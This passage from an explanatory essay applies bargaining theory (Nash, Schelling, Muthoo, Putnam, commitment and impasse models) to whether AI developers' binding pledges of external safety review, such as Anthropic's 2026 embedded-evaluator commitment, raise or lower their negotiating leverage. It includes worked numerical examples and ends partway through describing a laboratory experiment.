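# Whether binding commitments to external AI safety review increase or reduce developers' leverage

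## External safety review, binding commitments and bargaining leverage

External safety review is the examination of an AI developer's models or safety practices by a body the developer does not run. The developers discussed here train the most capable AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Review has typically meant a short outside test before a model's release, on terms the company set. In 2026 several of these companies promised longer-lasting arrangements. A developer that cannot easily withdraw such a promise is bound by it in every later negotiation with governments, customers and competitors. Whether this strengthens or weakens its bargaining position is disputed.

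The dispute centres on a promise made in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed his company to taking in embedded evaluators. These are outside reviewers who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee, check whether it keeps to its safety practices, and report incidents. He made the commitment unilaterally and called on governments to require the other leading companies to match it.

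Anthropic's commitment looks like a concession, since it lets outsiders watch its training runs and gets nothing signed in return. It could also be a bid for advantage, since the company that moves first may write the standard that the law later imposes on its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper's columnist answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who held that industries "as a rule" acquire the regulation they live under. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, collects readings of the essay that range from a marketing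 ploy before a share sale to a measure that is far too weak. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Neither he nor most of his critics are neutral, and the wording of the promise is not enough to judge it by. The answer also depends on who the developer is bargaining with, what the reviewer is allowed to do, and what the developer would lose by breaking the promise.

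### Who bargains, and over what

Leverage is a party's ability to move the terms of an agreement in its favor. A developer can have a lot of leverage over one counterpart and little over another, so it helps to consider each counterpart separately.

Developers bargain with regulators over the content of laws and the conditions for releasing a model. On 29 September 2026 six technology executives, including Amodei, signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they voluntarily accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the government's terms as an instruction for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. This can be described as a trade in which the President got a public promise without having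 to pass a law, and the companies avoided a law for the time being.

Bargaining with government customers is different, even when they belong to the same government. A defence ministry that buys access to a model has its own uses for it, and the developer may want to exclude some of them. The two sides bargain over conditions of use. The ministry's alternative to a deal is another supplier, and the developer's is other buyers.

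Rival developers seldom sign agreements with each other, and antitrust law limits what they may agree on, which is why Amodei's plan includes a waiver. Most bargaining over release dates and the pace of development is therefore tacit, with one company acting and then watching whether the others follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered Amodei by pledging the same employee-level access for evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Musk's reply outlined no specific policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, so he remained free to act as he liked.

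Developers also bargain with reviewers over access, time and publication, and here the developers have more leverage. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but got four. Under a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Using that power can weaken a developer's position elsewhere, because a review squeezed into four days is less useful as evidence for a regulator or a customer.

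### What a reviewer may do

Reviews vary in scope. Some evaluators measure capabilities, such as skill at hacking. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying, or assess the company's safety protocols. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers the safety and security practices of whole companies, which is much broader than testing a finished model. For bargaining, the scope of a review matters less than what the reviewer is allowed to do with its findings.

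Some reviewers can only report their findings to the developer. SecureBio is in this position in its current work on the biological and chemical weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, evaluators at SecureBio's level of access need approval to publish. The developer then decides whether a regulator ever hears of an unfavorable result.

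When an external reviewer can publish its findings, the developer no longer decides whether to disclose them. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It released the original review together with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and committed to publishing again if the revised report contained changes that materially affected its opinions. Anyone who deals with Anthropic can read these reviews, including those who want to use them against the company.

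A reviewer with the power to block can stop a training run or a release. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over new medicines, which no company may sell in the United States without its approval. The embedded evaluators described in Amodei's September essay do not have it. They verify, report and help to assess, but the company decides whether to release. If a reviewer could block a release, every negotiation about a release date would involve another party, because the developer could no longer promise a date by itself.

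### What makes a commitment binding

A binding commitment is a promise that its maker can't break or revise without losing something substantial. How binding it is depends on what a party loses by accepting less than it committed itself to. That loss can range from a week of bad press to a criminal penalty, and the usual forms of commitment can be roughly ranked from least to most binding.

A public pledge is the loosest kind of commitment. Signatories to the White House accord pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* makes clear that the accord is a one-page document that no court will enforce. Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that dropped its auditor would face embarrassment and might lose the President's goodwill.

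A written company policy is more specific, so outsiders can tell more easily when the company departs from it, but the company can still rewrite it alone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities through numbered safety levels. In the first version, the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy then in force lacked part of the promised definition, the detailed tests meant to serve as warning signs. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work and that the current policy did contain capability thresholds for level 4. Both statements can be true because the company had changed the promise before it had to keep it,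 which is the weakness of a written policy.

A contract gives someone outside the company a right to complain, and possibly to sue. OpenAI signed agreements of this kind with four assessors in November 2026. But a contract binds only for its term, and thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the team from one of the four, Apollo Research, will work inside OpenAI for four months.

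A commitment in a charter or trust is harder to undo, because managers who regret it need other people's consent to change it. If a company's founding documents forbade any release without outside review, the chief executive would have to persuade shareholders or trustees to change them, and might fail.

A statute is the most binding form of commitment, because only a legislature can repeal it and it usually carries penalties. Developers cannot enact one, but they can ask for it. No law yet requires outside evaluation of AI models, according to NPR; the European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers but does not require it. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, and says that Anthropic hopes to "formalize over time" the steps it has taken voluntarily. In effect, he is proposing to make his company's promise more binding and to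 extend it to its rivals.

The order is only rough. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. If he is right, a company that abandoned such a practice could lose staff it cannot replace, so a pledge might bind it more tightly than a contract with a small penalty for breach. The form of a commitment also doesn't determine how much power the reviewer has. A statute could give reviewers only the power to report, and a company could pledge in a blog post to let outsiders veto its releases.

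### How two parties divide a surplus

In economics, a standard measure of a party's leverage is the share it obtains of the surplus, which is what the parties gain together by agreeing, compared with not agreeing. Suppose a deal between a developer and a regulator on the release of a model would be worth 100 to the two of them together, and that both get nothing without it. They divide the 100 through terms such as the release date, the safeguards and the information the developer hands over.

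John Nash gave the classic answer in 1950. The situation he considers, in Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, is one in which two individuals can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Each has a disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement; Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes the pair of these payoffs as the "status quo". Call the developer's payoff d and the regulator's r. If the developer receives x, the regulator receives 100 − x, and the Nash solution is the x that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible:

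(x − d) × (100 − x − r)

The two gains always add up to 100 − d − r, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. So each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains:

x = d + (100 − d − r) / 2

If both disagreement payoffs are 0, each side gets 50 of the 100. If the developer instead has a fallback worth 20, such as a market abroad where it can release the model anyway, and the regulator still has nothing, they split the remaining 80 evenly. The developer ends with 60 and the regulator with 40. The deal now adds only 80 to what the parties would have had without it, but leverage is easier to follow as a share of the original 100, because the better fallback then appears as an increase from 50 to 60.

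Nash derived this rule from four conditions: the parties waste nothing, parties in identical positions get identical shares, the units of measurement make no difference, and removing options that nobody would have chosen does not change the result. Other arguments also lead to the even split. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that Ariel Rubinstein reached it by a different argument in 1982, and reaches it himself with a model in which each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that talks break down. In Rasmusen's model, the player who is more afraid of risk gets less. Including breakdowns is a useful corrective to the Nash solution, under which the parties always agree, because real negotiations sometimes end in impasse even when an agreement would have benefited both sides.

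### Three ways for a commitment to change the result

A commitment to external review can change which agreements are possible. If the developer can no longer accept any deal that gives it less than 60, the highest remaining product of the two sides' gains is at 60, and the regulator gets 40. This is how a negotiator gains by tying his own hands, as Thomas Schelling argued. But a commitment can also hurt the developer. If it has already promised months of review before each release, it can no longer bargain for quick releases, and if no remaining deal gives it more than 40, it gets 40. Under Nash's last condition, a commitment that rules out only deals below 30 leaves the outcome unchanged at 50.

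A commitment can also change what each party gets if they reach no agreement. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cases in which the parties can threaten each other, so that they also compete over these disagreement payoffs. Outside review may raise the developer's disagreement payoff, because customers who trust the reviewer will buy whether or not the regulator is satisfied. It may also raise the regulator's, because published findings give the regulator some of the information it would otherwise have had to bargain for. If the regulator's disagreement payoff rises to 20 and the developer's stays at 0, the developer gets 40 and the regulator 60. If both rise by 20, each party gets 50, as it would have without the commitment.

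External review can also affect leverage by changing what the regulator believes. Nash's bargaining model assumes that the parties know each other's payoffs, but a regulator can't see whether an AI developer's model is safe or whether the developer could walk away. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for the "verifiability" of promises about pace. Confirmation from a trustworthy reviewer helps a developer with good safeguards, while review hurts a developer that has been bluffing. If the reviewer finds that a model is months from being fit for release, the regulator learns that the threat to launch without a deal was empty and no longer has a reason to make concessions to prevent it.

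Some argue that a binding promise of external review strengthens a developer by preventing it from making certain concessions, so that others must concede instead. Others argue that the promise weakens the developer because it gives away something regulators and rivals would have made concessions to get, and leaves the developer less free to respond when a competitor moves. A third view is that developers can revise or narrow their promises so easily that nobody negotiating with them has reason to change an offer because of them.

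## The view that tied hands strengthen a developer

The case that a binding promise of review strengthens an AI developer rests on the idea that a negotiator can do better with fewer options, which the economist Thomas Schelling worked out in the 1950s. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding text of game theory, though he had not read the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea in practice. He set it out in full in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

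### The power to bind oneself

Schelling asks how two parties divide the gains from a deal, leaving aside how they find one that suits them both. In the earlier example, a developer and a regulator can share 100 but get nothing if they fail to agree. Any split gives both of them more than they would get without a deal, so each would settle for less than it demands, and the other knows this. Nash got around this difficulty by setting conditions that a division should meet, while Schelling looked for the answer in tactics. He argues that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", because a party that has made itself unable to accept less leaves the other to choose between the terms on offer and no deal.

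His main example is the sale of a house that the seller knows is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. Suppose, though, that the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it, and he can prove this by showing the seller the bet. If the seller would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets it at that price.

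The bet has a weakness shared by most contractual commitments. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling concludes that such contracts mostly move the negotiation to another person, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or less willing to give way. If the buyer had made the bet with many people, buying them all out might cost too much. A developer that has promised review in a contract with a single evaluator is like the buyer with one bet, because the evaluator can waive the clause and an important customer may be able to make that worthwhile.

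Few negotiators can find a bet like this, so Schelling describes other ways to commit. Before wage talks, union officials persuade their members that management can afford $2 and that any negotiator who comes back with much less is incompetent. If management had planned to offer $1.60, the officials would now lose their positions by accepting it. Other negotiators use agents who have no authority to concede. If a board of directors has authorized its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the seller gains nothing by arguing with the agent. An agent may also have different incentives from the person it represents. An insurance company might go to court over a claim that the motorist would settle, because the outcome affects the company's reputation in later accidents. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a chief executive whose board has forbidden any release before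 an outside review and will not meet again until after the customer's deadline.

Some of Schelling's examples involve no demand, and these come closest to external review. Trucks carry signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm and lock. Police officers write the license number on a numbered ticket before they speak to the driver, so any threat comes too late. Yale did not let its instructors change a grade once they had recorded it. In each case, pressure is pointless because the person under pressure cannot give what the other person wants. A developer that cannot release a model without a review is similarly protected from a customer who wants the model next week.

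A commitment strengthens a developer only if the other side knows about it and believes it. Schelling thought this hard to achieve, since often neither party is sure how strong a commitment is. He observed that principles are easier to hold to than odd figures. A union can take a stand on cost-of-living increases, but hardly on a wage of $2.07½. By the same reasoning, "no release without outside review" is easier to defend than a promise of 17 days of testing, because giving up one day looks trivial. But Schelling also advises negotiators to look for a reading of the opponent's commitment that permits the concession they want. A customer in a hurry could argue that a two-day test is also a review.

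The timing of a commitment also matters. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer there wins, because the other party can only take it or leave it. If two such offers cross in the mail, there is no sale. A developer therefore doesn't benefit from binding itself to review after a customer has adopted an equally firm rule against waiting.

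These examples make the tactic plausible but are weak evidence for it. Schelling admits that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of his writing on bargaining, argues that he misrepresents the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam that he uses to justify his approach, because he sees it through microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War. This criticism doesn't affect the logic of the house sale, but it does make it risky to assume that real negotiators are as easy to corner as the seller of the house.

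### How the cost of backing down becomes a larger share

Most commitments can be broken. A developer could skip a promised review, for example, and suffer for it. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, argues that commitments of this kind help only if breaking them would do enough harm to the party that made them. He compares two governments in a territorial dispute. One is unelected and can retreat from its public demands with almost no consequences. The other is a minority government in a strong democracy and would be badly damaged by retreating. The second government can therefore expect to get more of the land.

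Muthoo (1996) turns this into a formal result in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*. Two parties divide a surplus of 1, and each announces at the same time what share it wants. If the demands total more than 1, the parties settle by Nash's rule, but a party that accepts less than it demanded also incurs a penalty. In the simplest version, the penalty is k times the shortfall. With k = 3, a party that settles for 0.1 less than it demanded loses that 0.1 and a further 0.3.

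Giving up a point therefore costs A 1 + kA points, and it costs B 1 + kB. Nash's rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two payoffs, and for a small concession the product falls least if the party that loses the smaller proportion of its payoff gives way. Suppose the two demands add up to exactly 1 and A considers asking for slightly more. One of them must then give something up. If the concession would cost B a smaller proportion of its payoff than it would cost A, it comes out of B's share, so A gains by asking. If it would cost A the smaller proportion, B is the one who gains by asking for more. Neither has a reason to raise its demand only when the proportions are equal:

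(1 + kA) / A's share = (1 + kB) / B's share

Since the shares add up to 1, this gives

A's share = (1 + kA) / (2 + kA + kB)

If backing down costs neither party anything, both k's are 0 and A gets one half, as in Nash's original solution. If kA is 3 and kB is 0, A gets 4/5, or 80 of the 100. A gains less from each further unit of cost. With kB at 0, raising kA from 0 to 1 moves A's share from 50 to 67, while raising it from 3 to 9 only moves it from 80 to 91. If both k's are 3, A is back at 50, because the split depends on how A's cost compares with B's. Muthoo proves that, for a wider class of penalties and under certain assumptions, there is a single equilibrium and a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of backing down.

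Neither party incurs the penalty in this equilibrium, because A demands 80 and B demands 20, and those demands are compatible. So a developer that would suffer badly from breaking its promise of review need not suffer at all, provided that the other side can work out how badly it would suffer. In Schelling's imaginary society the fastest party wins, but in Muthoo's model the parties announce their demands simultaneously, and the one with the most to lose by retreating wins.

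Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaces Nash's rule with a second round. If the parties' demands are incompatible, each either sticks to its own or accepts the other's offer, and if both stick they get nothing. The result is a range of possible divisions. With costs of 3 and 0, his formula gives A at least 75 of the 100, and with costs of 3 and 3 it gives A between 43 and 57. This supports the direction of Muthoo's result but not the exact figure. Dutta also explains why a committed party should not ask for everything. If B has some backing-out cost too, a very large demand by A can leave B with so little that B prefers no deal to conceding, which makes B's own commitment credible. A developer could make this mistake by using its review promise to demand a delay so long that the customer would rather have no contract.

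Political scientists have applied the same reasoning to public statements. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar 2005) finds that negotiators gain leverage from promises made in front of their constituents when breaking those promises would hurt them politically at home. *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2009) shows that such promises can give leverage even when each side already knows everything about the other, so the leverage doesn't depend on revealing how determined the negotiator already was.

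It is hard to say what k would be for an AI developer. It would include the loss of customers who stop trusting the company and of employees who leave, such as those who, according to Amodei, joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. The simple formula also assumes that the penalty for a concession grows in proportion to its size. But the public might react just as angrily to a review cut by two days as to one cut by two weeks, in which case a developer that had already broken its promise would lose little by conceding more. Dutta notes that in an earlier model, by Vincent Crawford in 1982, the penalty did not depend on the size of the concession, and the parties learned it only after making their demands. Crawford used that model to study how commitment leads to inefficient outcomes, including impasse when both sides commit.

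### Reviewers as ratifiers

Negotiators often cannot conclude an agreement alone. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At the second, their constituents accept or reject it but cannot amend it without reopening the talks. Putnam calls the set of agreements that a constituency would accept its "win-set". He uses "ratification" broadly, to cover both the US Senate's formal votes on treaties and a labor union's ability to defeat an austerity program that its government has negotiated by refusing to cooperate with it.

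A large win-set makes agreement more likely because it is more likely to overlap with the other side's. It also lets the other side press the negotiator for concessions, since they know that the negotiator's constituents would accept a worse deal. A negotiator with a small win-set can reply that he would like to agree but could never get the proposal accepted at home. When the United States negotiated the Panama Canal Treaty, the Secretary of State warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators, and President Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further concessions would endanger ratification.

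Suppose a developer would otherwise split the surplus of 100 evenly with its counterpart, but it needs the consent of a body that rejects any deal giving the developer less than 70. By Nash's rule, the developer then gets 70 and the counterpart 30, although the body has added nothing to the surplus.

This works only if the counterpart will accept 30. If it has an alternative worth 35, no division satisfies both it and the ratifier, so the deal fails and the developer gets nothing. Without the ratifier, the developer would have received 32.5. A developer that doesn't know the counterpart's alternative risks this outcome. Suppose the alternative is equally likely to be worth 10 or 40. Without a ratifier, the developer gets 45 in the first case and 30 in the second, or 37.5 on average. With the ratifier, it gets 70 or nothing, which averages 35, so the constraint leaves it slightly worse off.

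Putnam's account of the 1978 economic summit in Bonn shows how a constrained negotiator can limit this danger. Congress had blocked Carter's energy program, and the other governments doubted that he could deliver what he offered on oil prices. The American negotiators had to convince them that domestic politics severely limited what the President could promise, and that he could keep the promises he made. A developer under mandatory review must likewise convince a customer that it cannot skip the review, and that the model will arrive once the review is over. If it proves only the first, the customer may insist that the developer secure some room to negotiate before talks begin, as Putnam says opponents of this tactic do. That could mean asking the reviewer to approve a shorter timetable in advance.

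Later work turned Putnam's idea into formal models. In 1997, Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff modelled trade talks in which a legislature must approve the result. In 2001, Ahmer Tarar studied bargaining with domestic constraints on both sides, which matters here because regulators also have ratifiers, such as legislatures and courts. If the developer's ratifier insists on 70 and the regulator's insists on 40, no agreement is possible.

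How far a reviewer resembles a ratifier depends on its powers. A reviewer that can block a release is a ratifier in the full sense. A reviewer that can only publish leaves the developer free to concede but makes conceding more damaging, which corresponds to a higher k in Muthoo's model. If the reviewer reports only to the developer, the other side may never learn of a concession, and the developer gains little or no leverage. On this view, the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan, who cannot block a release, may give Anthropic somewhat more leverage, but they don't let the company tell a customer that the decision isn't its to make.

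### Which deals the constraint rules out

In all these examples, the ratifier wanted more for the negotiator than the negotiator would otherwise have got. A ratifier that forbids any deal giving the developer more than 40 binds the developer just as firmly, but lowers the developer's share from 50 to 40. So a constraint helps the party it binds only if it rules out the deals the other side would have pressed for.

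A binding commitment to external review can increase or reduce a developer's leverage, depending on the other party. A defence ministry, for example, might want a model immediately and ask the developer to skip the review. The developer would take the blame if something went wrong, so suppose that any deal without a review gives it less than 60 of the 100, and any deal with one gives it at least 60. A binding promise of review then guarantees the developer at least 60 in any deal, which is more than the even split. Like the Yale instructor, the developer can refuse without having to defend its refusal.

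Suppose instead that a regulator asks for the review, the developer would rather avoid it, and every deal that includes it leaves the developer with 40 or less. The same promise now rules out all the deals the developer prefers, so the developer can get at most 40. The promise cannot help the developer resist, because it forbids only deals the regulator did not want anyway. A promise might still help with the details. If a company's charter guaranteed that reviewers' reports stayed confidential, its managers could tell a regulator who wanted publication that they had no power to agree. But unlike the seller of the house, a government can change the law to override the charter.

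It is also doubtful whether a binding commitment gives a developer more leverage over its rivals. Schelling gives the example of a driver who speeds up until he cannot stop, so that the other driver has to yield. A developer that binds itself to weeks of outside review before each release does nearly the opposite, because its rivals learn that it will not speed up.

A constraint that favors the regulator can still benefit the developer if there would be no deal without it. Schelling points out that corporations have a legal right to be sued. A company that no one can sue cannot make a binding promise, so others will hesitate to lend to it or sign contracts with it. Suppose a regulator would refuse any release because it does not trust the developer to keep its safeguards in place afterward. If binding review removes that doubt, the developer may get only 40 of the 100, but without the review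 it would get nothing. Here the developer gains because the regulator can hold it to its promise, whereas with the defence ministry it gained because it could not concede.

### What the other side can see

Schelling calls commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. When a party stakes its reputation on a demand, he adds, both the demand and the final outcome have to become public, because if the outcome stays secret, the party can retreat without harming its reputation. He expected a party without a public of its own to try to exclude the other side's public for this reason. Secrecy is an obstacle in defence contracts, where the public may never find out whether a developer delivered a model before its review was complete.

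Massey (2014), in *Essays on the use of commitment and tough negotiation tactics in bargaining*, examines the choice between committing and bluffing. If the opponent cannot tell the two apart, it will react to both the same way, so a negotiator may as well bluff and keep its freedom. Two outcomes are then stable. Either negotiators really commit and their opponents give in, or negotiators bluff and their opponents ignore them. Massey finds that commitment is more likely to prevail when opponents have a better chance of discovering a bluff. He also finds that being able to discover bluffs may hurt opponents in the long run, because they face more commitments that they have to give in to. A customer that presses for proof of a developer's review obligations may therefore be helping the developer.

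Two older results are more pessimistic. Kyle Bagwell showed in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that even a slight flaw in observation can destroy the advantage of moving first. Suppose a customer is certain that a developer has bound itself to review, and the customer's information about this is right 99 times out of 100. If that information then indicates that the developer is not bound, the customer will assume it is an error and make the same offer. The developer can therefore stay unbound and lose nothing, so the customer had no good reason to be certain. Michael Katz reached a related conclusion in 1991 about agents with secret contracts. If the other side cannot see the agent's instructions, a principal can claim to have given tough ones while privately giving whatever instructions suit it best, so the other side has little reason to believe the claim.

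Neither result settles the matter. Bagwell's applies when the parties do not choose at random between moves. Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that if the parties may do so, there is also an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, and they argued that it is the more reasonable prediction. Levent Koçkesen and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that appointing an agent can bring a strategic advantage even when the other side cannot observe the contract at all, though their result depends partly on what that side believes when it sees something unexpected. A commitment that the other side observes with slight error can therefore keep most of its value, but this is not guaranteed.

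Customers can learn from a published review, such as METR's of Anthropic's risk report, that a review took place, but not whether Anthropic could have refused one. Schelling's argument depends on whether the developer could have refused. Customers could find this out from contracts between developers and evaluators if the parties published the clauses on waiver and termination. A charter provision or a statute would make it clearer, because customers could read who has to agree before the developer may skip a review.

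## The view that a binding commitment gives leverage away

Schelling's house buyer could safely bet against himself because the seller had made no such bet. Suppose the house is worth $14,000 to the seller, and he had promised to pay a friend $5,000 if he sold it for less than $19,000. A sale at $16,000 would leave him with only $11,000, so he would refuse it, and the buyer's bet would make the buyer refuse any higher price. They would fail to trade even though the house is worth $6,000 more to the buyer than to the seller.

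A developer that binds itself to external review can end up in the same position, because regulators and customers can commit themselves too. The reviewer may also exploit the developer's dependence, or a government may decide it would rather punish the developer than accept its terms.

### When both sides try to commit

Schelling himself argued that two parties who choose their commitments at the same time, each unsure what the other will do, run a severe risk of impasse, according to *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025). Vincent Crawford first formalized the argument in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) presents a simpler version of his model. Two parties announce what they want. If the demands are incompatible, each learns privately what it would lose by backing down, which is either nothing or more than the whole surplus. A party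 that would lose more than the surplus is stuck with its demand, while one that would lose nothing can concede. Each is therefore tempted to demand a lot, hoping that it will be stuck and the other will be free to concede. Sometimes both are stuck, and they get nothing. Dutta shows that if the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium of the model includes some risk of impasse.

A small example shows why sensible negotiators take such a risk. A developer and a regulator are negotiating over the release of a model, with a surplus of 100 to divide, and each tries to secure 70 by binding itself. The developer tries to write a clause into its charter that keeps reviewers' reports confidential. The regulator promises the legislature that it will publish them. Each attempt succeeds independently with probability q. An attempt might fail because the developer's shareholders are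 happy to amend the charter, for example, or because the legislators don't care about the promise. If only one attempt succeeds, that side gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both fail, they split the surplus evenly. If both succeed, there is no deal.

When both sides try, a given side is the only one to succeed with probability q(1 − q), and the only one to fail with the same probability. Both fail with probability (1 − q)². Each side can therefore expect

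70q(1 − q) + 30q(1 − q) + 50(1 − q)² = 50(1 − q²)

A side that abstains while the other tries gets 30 if the other succeeds and 50 if the other fails, so its expected payoff is 50 − 20q. By the same reasoning, a side that tries while the other abstains can expect 50 + 20q. With q at 0.3, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Regulator tries | Regulator abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tries** | 45.5 each | Developer 56, regulator 44 |
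| **Developer abstains** | Developer 44, regulator 56 | 50 each |

Whatever the regulator does, the developer does better by trying to commit. It gets 45.5 rather than 44 if the regulator also tries, and 56 rather than 50 if the regulator doesn't. The same holds for the regulator, so both try, and each gets 45.5 instead of the 50 it would have had if neither had tried. Together they lose 9 of the 100, because 9 percent of the time both commitments hold and the release never happens.

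With demands of 70, this reasoning holds only if q, the chance that an attempt to commit succeeds, is below 0.4. If q is 0.6, a side that expects the other to try gets 38 on average by abstaining and 32 by also trying. One side should then abstain, but each would prefer the other to do so.

Each side also chooses how much to demand, however, and in this example a higher demand is no less likely to stick, so each side gains by asking for more than 70. If both try to commit to the full 100, each still expects 50(1 − q²), but a side that abstains now expects only 50(1 − q), which is always less. At q = 0.9, a side expects 9.5 from trying and 5 from abstaining. Both sides therefore try, and 81 percent of the time they get nothing. Dutta reports that Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached this conclusion in 2008. In their model, commitments that may fail always bring a risk of impasse, and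 both parties demand everything.

The parties in that model can end up in conflict even though they have no secrets from each other when they choose their demands. *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information* (Miettinen, 2022) presents this as the main finding of the recent literature, because economists had generally held that two parties who know each other's situation will not waste what they could share. An earlier version of the work, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), is even bleaker. It finds that when irrevocable commitments require little sacrifice, either the parties disagree with high probability or one of them takes the whole surplus, and no compromise in between is stable. It concludes that the only workable alternative to wasteful conflict is for one party to have clear authority over the other. In a dispute between a company and a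 state, the company is unlikely to have that authority.

### When impasse is likely and when it is not

Under Muthoo's formula, the party with more to lose by backing down gets more. The two sides never reach an impasse, because each can work out how much the other would lose by backing down before it makes a demand. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the parties know and how the commitments work.

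Dutta objects to the assumption that a large demand is as likely to hold as a modest one, because a very large demand strengthens the other side's commitment. In his model, the cost of backing out can take any value in a range, and both parties learn the costs almost exactly after making their demands. Neither side then demands everything. Impasse disappears if both face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and high costs are sufficiently likely.

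He illustrates this with the activist Anna Hazare's campaign for an anti-corruption law in India. Hazare and the government made incompatible demands, and nobody knew whom the public would support. Polls, press coverage and rallies then showed that Hazare had enormous support and would lose it by retreating, while the government had less to lose. The government backed down. A dispute over external review could go the same way if the public took sides. But few voters follow the terms on which an evaluator gets access to a model, and if nobody learns how much a retreat would hurt the developer, the dispute is closer to Crawford's model than to Dutta's.

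Whether the parties reach an impasse also depends on how long commitments last. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) write that the 2008 impasse arises when the parties can commit only before talks begin, they cannot undo a commitment, making one costs little, and it may fail. When they instead let commitments lapse after each round, the parties agree at once. The side making the offer has no reason to commit, since it can wait to see what the other side insists on and offer exactly that. Only the side receiving the offer commits, and it takes everything beyond what the proposer could get by waiting. A developer that sends a customer a draft contract would be the proposer in this model and would gain nothing by committing.

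A charter provision on external review fits the conditions for impasse fairly well. The developer adopts it before the talks, it is hard to undo, it costs little to draft, and it is uncertain whether shareholders or courts will uphold it. A pledge that the company can revise between rounds does not meet these conditions. The features that make a commitment binding also make an impasse likely here, although the opposing view holds that these features give the commitment its value.

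In practice, the loss may be a delay. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) finds that commitments that persist but wear off at random lead to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will weaken first. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) likewise finds that talks can begin with extreme demands that soften over time. It also finds that parties settle immediately, even when backing down carries a penalty, if they know each other well and would renegotiate any plan that left both worse off. Delay can be nearly as bad as no deal for an AI developer, because a model released six months late may already be behind its competitors.

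Chlaß and Miettinen tested some of this in the laboratory, with more encouraging results. Pairs of participants had 12 euros to divide. One proposed a division, and the other set the least she would accept. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, neither could commit in advance. In another, the responder could announce a binding minimum first, and in a third, both could do so at the same time. If people care only about money, the responder should demand 10 euros whenever she can commit, and the proposer has no reason to commit.

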